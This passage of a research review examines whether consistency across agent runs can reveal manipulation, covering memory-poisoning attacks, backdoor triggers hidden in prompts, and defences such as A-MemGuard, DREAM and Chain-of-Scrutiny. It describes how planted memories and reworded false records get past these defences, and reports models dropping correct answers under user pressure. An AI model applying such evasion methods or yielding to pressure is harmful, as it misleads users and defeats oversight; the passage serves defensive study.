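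They used the estimate as a training reward in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that GASP also uses, so an agent got a higher reward when the network predicted less divergence. They tested four Qwen models on ToolSandbox (general tasks such as managing a calendar) and τ²-bench (simulated airline customer service). The table gives a progress score, which is higher when agents get further and do so sooner, and the score's relative variation, which is its standard deviation between runs divided by its average.

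| Model and benchmark | Progress score, before → after | Relative variation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToolSandbox | 0.27 → 0.34 | 0.90 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolSandbox | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.38 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolSandbox | 0.41 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ToolSandbox | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, τ²-bench | 0.20 → 0.27 | 1.32 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-bench | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
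| Qwen3.5-4B, τ²-bench | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, τ²-bench | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

Relative variation fell in seven of the eight cases, and progress rose in all of them. However, relative variation also falls when the average rises and the spread stays the same. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the spread, which fell by about 39% for Qwen2.5-3B on ToolSandbox but only about 2% for Qwen3.5-4B on the same benchmark. In the second case, nearly all the apparent gain in consistency comes from better average performance. The tests are also small, with eight tasks per benchmark for the Qwen2.5 models.

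In direct comparisons of new Qwen2.5-7B runs, training with the consistency reward reduced divergence on ToolSandbox from 0.672 to 0.317, but the share of runs that fully succeeded also fell, from 29.7% to 25.0%. On τ²-bench, divergence barely changed, from 0.873 to 0.875, and the share that fully succeeded rose from 11.2% to 12.5%. Imitating expert solutions worked better on τ²-bench, reducing divergence to 0.800 and raising the share that fully succeeded to 25.0%.

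The reward does not depend on whether the agent is right. An agent that gave the same useless reply every time would have a divergence of zero, the best possible score. Abichandani and colleagues think their agents avoided this because the network learned from runs by a fairly capable agent, which included no such replies. On one τ²-bench task, though, training made Qwen2.5-7B fail more often, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The standard deviation across its runs also fell, from 0.518 to 0.354, because more of them failed in the same way.

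## Can consistency reveal manipulation?

The case for using consistency to detect manipulation has four steps:

1. Someone can corrupt an agent's reasoning, tool results or memory partway through a task.
2. The final answer may not show it.
3. The corruption changes the trajectory.
4. Comparing trajectories may therefore expose the corruption.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. Attackers can plant records in an agent's memory with an ordinary email, and Foerster and colleagues altered a model's training data in a way that diverted many of its reasoning traces but few of its answers.

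The third step is weaker because a change can be detected only if there is something unchanged to compare it with and the change stands out from the agent's ordinary variation. For example, a run that invites the wrong Dave scores higher on argument consistency than a harmless run that only changes some wording.

The best evidence for the third step comes from *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which turned harmless and malicious records from a safety dataset into graphs of entities and their relations. On average, the two kinds of graph shared less than 1% of their structure. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how much two sets of harmless records overlap, which could also be very little if they concern different events. A false record that imitates ordinary office news would also be harder to distinguish from a harmless one, since "Dave has a new address" has the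 same structure whether or not it is true.

### Ten runs of one request

Suppose an operator runs the meeting request ten times from the same starting point and counts two runs as matching if they invite the same person. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a planted memory causes all ten runs to invite the same wrong person, all 45 pairs match.

If the memory misleads three runs in one way and the other seven agree, there are 3 matching pairs among the misled runs and 21 among the rest. That is 24 of 45, or 0.53. For $n$ runs of which $m$ are misled in the same way,

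$$\text{agreement} = \frac{m(m-1) + (n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Swapping $m$ and $n-m$ doesn't change the formula's result, so seven misled runs and three correct ones also score 0.53. A majority vote would then choose the wrong Dave. The score shows that the runs disagree, but not which are right.

A split of seven to three also doesn't show that anyone attacked the agent. It involves only two kinds of behaviour, and the models in Mehta's study averaged more than two different action sequences per question without any attack. An operator who treated every such split as a sign of manipulation would get many false alarms on difficult tasks.

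If the memory misleads each run independently with probability $p$, the chance that ten runs contain both kinds of result is

$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}$$

This is 0.97 when $p$ is 0.3, 0.40 when $p$ is 0.05, and 0.10 when $p$ is 0.99. Repeated runs therefore often expose intermittent corruption but rarely expose an attack that almost always works.

Runs are also probably not independent when the attack is a planted memory. All ten runs search the same memory with the same request, so a typical retrieval system returns the same records each time, and only the model's response to them can vary. The success rates in *MemoryDojo* are mostly well below 50%, but they are averages over many tasks, so they do not show how often all the runs are misled together. An attack with a 20% success rate might mislead every run on a fifth of the tasks, or a fifth of the runs on every task, and repeating a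 request would reveal the attack only in the second case, where the runs disagree.

### Repeating a request and changing it

To measure consistency across runs, an operator keeps everything fixed and checks how much the system varies by itself. To measure consistency under change, the operator alters one input or step and checks what difference that makes. Repeating identical runs can't reveal corruption that is constant across them, but altering the right input or step can.

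For example, the operator could run the meeting request ten times with memory and ten times without, then compare each run with memory to each run without it, for a total of 100 pairs. The table assumes that the agent without memory always uses Dave's address from the company address book.

| What the memory contains | Agreement among runs with memory | Agreement among runs without memory | Match between the two groups |
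|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Dave's address | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A false address that misleads every run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A false address that misleads three runs in ten | 0.53 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A true record of Dave's new address | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison detects the false address that misleads every run, but a true update gives exactly the same scores. The scores show only that the memory affected the result. To find out whether it should have, the operator needs either a clean run they have reason to trust, with a memory known to be sound, or an independent source such as Dave himself.

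Researchers can supply the clean run because they make the alteration themselves, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured how errors spread between agents. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, did the same for memory in October 2026, with six recent models including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a question only if the agent behaved correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. If $E$ is the set of these questions, the attack success rate is

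$$\frac{\text{number of questions in } E \text{ on which the altered memory produces the unwanted behaviour}}{\text{number of questions in } E}$$

This removes failures that would have happened anyway, but it also leaves out every task that the agent can do only with its memory, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Operators have the same problem, because switching off the memory is a poor test of an agent that needs it.

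Pan and colleagues' results also make it harder to define a clean memory. In some tests, every record was genuine and described a success. They changed only which experiences the agent kept, or the order in which it combined them into lasting memories, but even these changes could lead to bad decisions later. If an agent remembers three times a shortcut worked but not the one time it failed, checking whether each record is true won't reveal the omission. So the operator has to trust how the agent formed its memory as well as what is in it.

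Checking against an independent source can add little overhead when the question is what the agent itself did. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) deals with false records of completed safety checks in an agent's memory. Its defence compares these records with what the agent executed, with an overhead of about 0.12% of one call to the model. Judging the records by their content was much less reliable. When a language model reworded the false records, SENTINEL, a defence that looks for signs of forgery in the text, gave no protection on any model tested. But a log of the agent's actions cannot confirm a fact about the outside world, such as Dave's address.

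Metadata about how records arrived may also provide evidence of manipulation. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave signs there that defences reading only the content would miss.

### Keeping an answer under pressure

Another way to test consistency under change is to challenge a model's answer without giving it new evidence. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (February 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to expertise, popular opinion or hurt feelings, and two proposed a specific wrong answer.

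Their main measure gives more weight to early rounds. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model is right in round $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$\sum_i s_i \gamma^i \qquad \text{with } 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Because $\gamma$ is below one half, the model loses more from a mistake in one round than it can gain in all later rounds combined. Eight of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5, scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the older comparison model, although the differences were small to moderate (0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations).

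The last column of the table follows from the counts that Li, Krishnan and Padman give for each model.

| Model | Right at first | Average accuracy under challenge | Abandoned a right answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% |
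| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |

The most accurate model was also the least steady. This may partly be a selection effect, because a more accurate model gets more of the hard questions right and may have lower confidence in those answers. Many of the changes were temporary. In half of the cases where Claude 4.5 dropped a correct answer, it was wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to it. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

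The researchers challenged only correct answers, so steadiness always counts as good in this experiment. A model that never changed its answers, even when the user tried to correct it, would get a perfect score. The challenges also came openly from the user, so the results are only indirect evidence about planted memories, which an agent may treat as its own knowledge.

In Li, Krishnan and Padman's study, a model's confidence would have given an operator little help in spotting trouble in a single run. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. It averaged 93.5% and hardly varied, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its correlation with correctness was 0.07, which was not significant, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.57, barely above chance. Mehta likewise found that agents' own confidence ratings were close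 to useless.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that models abandoned 9.3% of their least confident right answers and 6.2% of their most confident ones. Each group had 193 answers, so the difference is about six answers and could easily be chance. A defence that adds confidence scores to the conversation did not help either. GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% to 98.4% with measured confidence, and 98.9% with random numbers instead. They suggest reasons why random numbers might help, but accuracy was so close to the maximum that the differences mean little. It is safer to conclude that the measured confidence contained almost no useful information.

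The steadiness of the reasoning itself may be a better warning sign. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Huang, Kwak and An studied models reasoning about moral questions in four steps. At each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, based on how much the reasoning relied on considerations such as duties, consequences and character. A trajectory drifts when the theory with the most points changes from one step to the next. The researchers examined whether consistency within a trajectory predicts consistency under change.

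One study took 20 steady and 20 drifting trajectories from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and tried three ways of persuading the model to change each judgement.

| Kind of persuasion | Steady trajectories that changed | Drifting trajectories that changed |
|---|---|---|
| An argument about consequences | 40% | 80% |
| An appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 70% | 85% |
| All 120 trials | 68.3% | 88.3% |

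The overall difference is 12 trials out of 60, and 8 of the 12 come from the argument about consequences. The reported significance ($p = 0.015$) is also probably too strong, because the test treats the three trials from each trajectory as independent. Any modification the model reported to its judgement counted as a change, not only a reversal. The result is worth following up because an operator could measure drift in a single run. But models usually gave way even when their trajectories were steady, so steadiness does not guarantee that a model will resist.

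### Comparing memories with one another

Wei and colleagues' defence, A-MemGuard, looks for disagreement between memories within one request. The agent retrieves several records, four by default, and the model reasons about the request separately with each one. The software reduces each piece of reasoning to a path of entities and relations, $\rho_i$, and scores how far it diverges from the rest. It keeps only the records whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

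$$M_{\text{kept}} = \{\, m_i : \text{divergence}(\rho_i,\ \{\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K\}) \le \tau \,\}$$

It also stores the rejected paths as "lessons" and compares later plans with them. If three records lead to Dave's usual address and one leads to a stranger's, the agent ignores the fourth as an outlier.

Wei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3 model, each with two retrieval systems. The table gives the range across the four combinations for attacks that planted records directly.

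| Attack success | Without A-MemGuard | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, planted record retrieved | 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Health records, final result affected | 100% | 6% to 36% |
| Question answering, final result affected | 28% to 54% | 18% to 43% |

The claimed reduction of over 95% matches the results for the retrieval stage on health records but not the final results. In the weakest case, on question answering, the defence reduced attack success only from 48% to 43%. It worked better against records planted through ordinary queries, reducing attack success from about 67% to about 25%. The change in accuracy on harmless health-record requests ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12.

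Retrieving more records made the defence stronger. In one health-records setting, raising the number from two to eight reduced final attack success from 42% to 4%. This makes sense because the method depends on a majority, and two records that disagree do not have one. Retrieving more records also requires more computation on each request.

The method assumes that most of an agent's memories are harmless, but its result depends on the majority among the records the agent retrieves. The false memories in *Utility Under Attack* were rare in the store but numerous on the topic of each question. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, found that once planted entries had become the consensus, attacks succeeded in all 50 health-record trials with A-MemGuard switched on. True news can also look false, because when Dave really does change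 his address, the first record of it disagrees with all the others.

Torres and colleagues object that many memory systems store facts, which have no reasoning paths to compare. This objection comes from their discussion of earlier work rather than from a test, and it is only partly right. A-MemGuard has the model produce the reasoning at the time of the request, so a stored fact can still lead to a path. If the memory holds five records of Dave's address, the method can compare the paths they lead to. But personal assistants often have just one record of a fact, with no other record of it to compare. The other records that the agent retrieves may be about Dave's projects or his last meeting, and their paths would differ from the address path whether the address was true or false.

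A rival defence called DREAM avoids the repeated reasoning. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, add small random changes to the numerical form of each stored record, measure how it responds, and gradually give less weight to records that score well below average. They report that DREAM runs up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and uses up to 37.7% fewer tokens. It also assumes that only a small share of records is malicious, because a large group of planted records would shift the average. The score adds up three signals, but the "semantic coherence" signal is calculated entirely from the stability signal, so it adds no new information about the record.

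### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some constant corruption is visible inside a single run. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues consider a dishonest service that adds hidden instructions to a user's prompt, so that the model picks a certain option whenever a trigger appears. The defence has the model reason in detail before it answers, then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. In one example, the model was asked what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. Its reasoning pointed to the object's distance, but its answer was the object's size, the option the attacker had chosen.

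Without the defence, GPT-4 gave the planted answer to every triggered question in several of the tests, so repeated runs would have agreed. In the 2024 version of *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, the defence detected an average of 80% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 82% on Gemini and Llama 3, and 91% on GPT-4. It detected only 68% to 78% of attacks that used either of two subtler kinds of trigger.

False alarms are a serious problem. On three sets of general-knowledge and science questions, the defence flagged between 3% and 28% of harmless inputs, depending on the model. On arithmetic, it flagged 57% to 77%. Suppose 1% of questions contain a trigger. With GPT-4's detection and false-alarm rates on arithmetic (91% and 57%), the share of alarms that are real is

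$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.91}{0.01 \times 0.91 + 0.99 \times 0.57} \approx 0.016$$

Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be real. Even with its best rates, on the science questions (95% detection and 3% false alarms), about three quarters of alarms would be false. Mismatches between reasoning and answer are too common in models that nobody has attacked for an alarm to be reliable. Kim and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers in training can produce such mismatches by itself.

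An attacker can also try to corrupt the reasoning so that it matches the answer. When Li, Mao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, the defence still detected 82% of attacks, compared with 86% without this step. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one prompt-based attack on one older model. ShadowCoT and SEED produce whole solutions that lead to the wrong answer, so a check that looks only for a mismatch between reasoning and answer has little to detect.

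### Does training for agreement entrench shared errors?

A reward for agreement favours whatever an agent already does most often. Suppose an agent has two possible answers to each of two questions, and is right 60% of the time on the first and 40% of the time on the second. Its accuracy is 50%, and on each question two runs agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If training raises agreement to 1, the agent will always be right on the first question and always wrong on the second. Its accuracy is still 50%, but comparing runs no longer shows that its answer to the second question is unreliable. Similarly, if a planted memory caused a wrong answer in 60% of runs before training, it would cause one in every run afterwards.

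Only two results suggest that this happens in practice, and they are weak evidence. Abichandani and colleagues' training made failures more uniform on only one task. In Mehta's small temperature test, accuracy stayed the same, but the test involved no training. Neither experiment rewarded agreement while a planted error was present.

Huang, Kwak and An had six OpenAI models judge 100 moral scenarios in a fixed series of steps. Accuracy was 60.8% when the models could use any ethical theory and 53.4% when their instructions forced them to be consistent by using only one. Without the fixed steps, the restriction made almost no difference (53.8% and 54.0%). The drop with fixed steps shows that making a model's reasoning more uniform can make its answers worse. It does not prove that consistency itself was harmful, because the 53.4% is an average over all five theories, some of which probably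 suited the scenarios badly.

Rewarding correct answers avoids the problem, because runs then agree only to the extent that they are right. Li and colleagues' adversarial training does this, but it needs problems with known answers. An operator who has those answers doesn't need to use agreement as a substitute for correctness.
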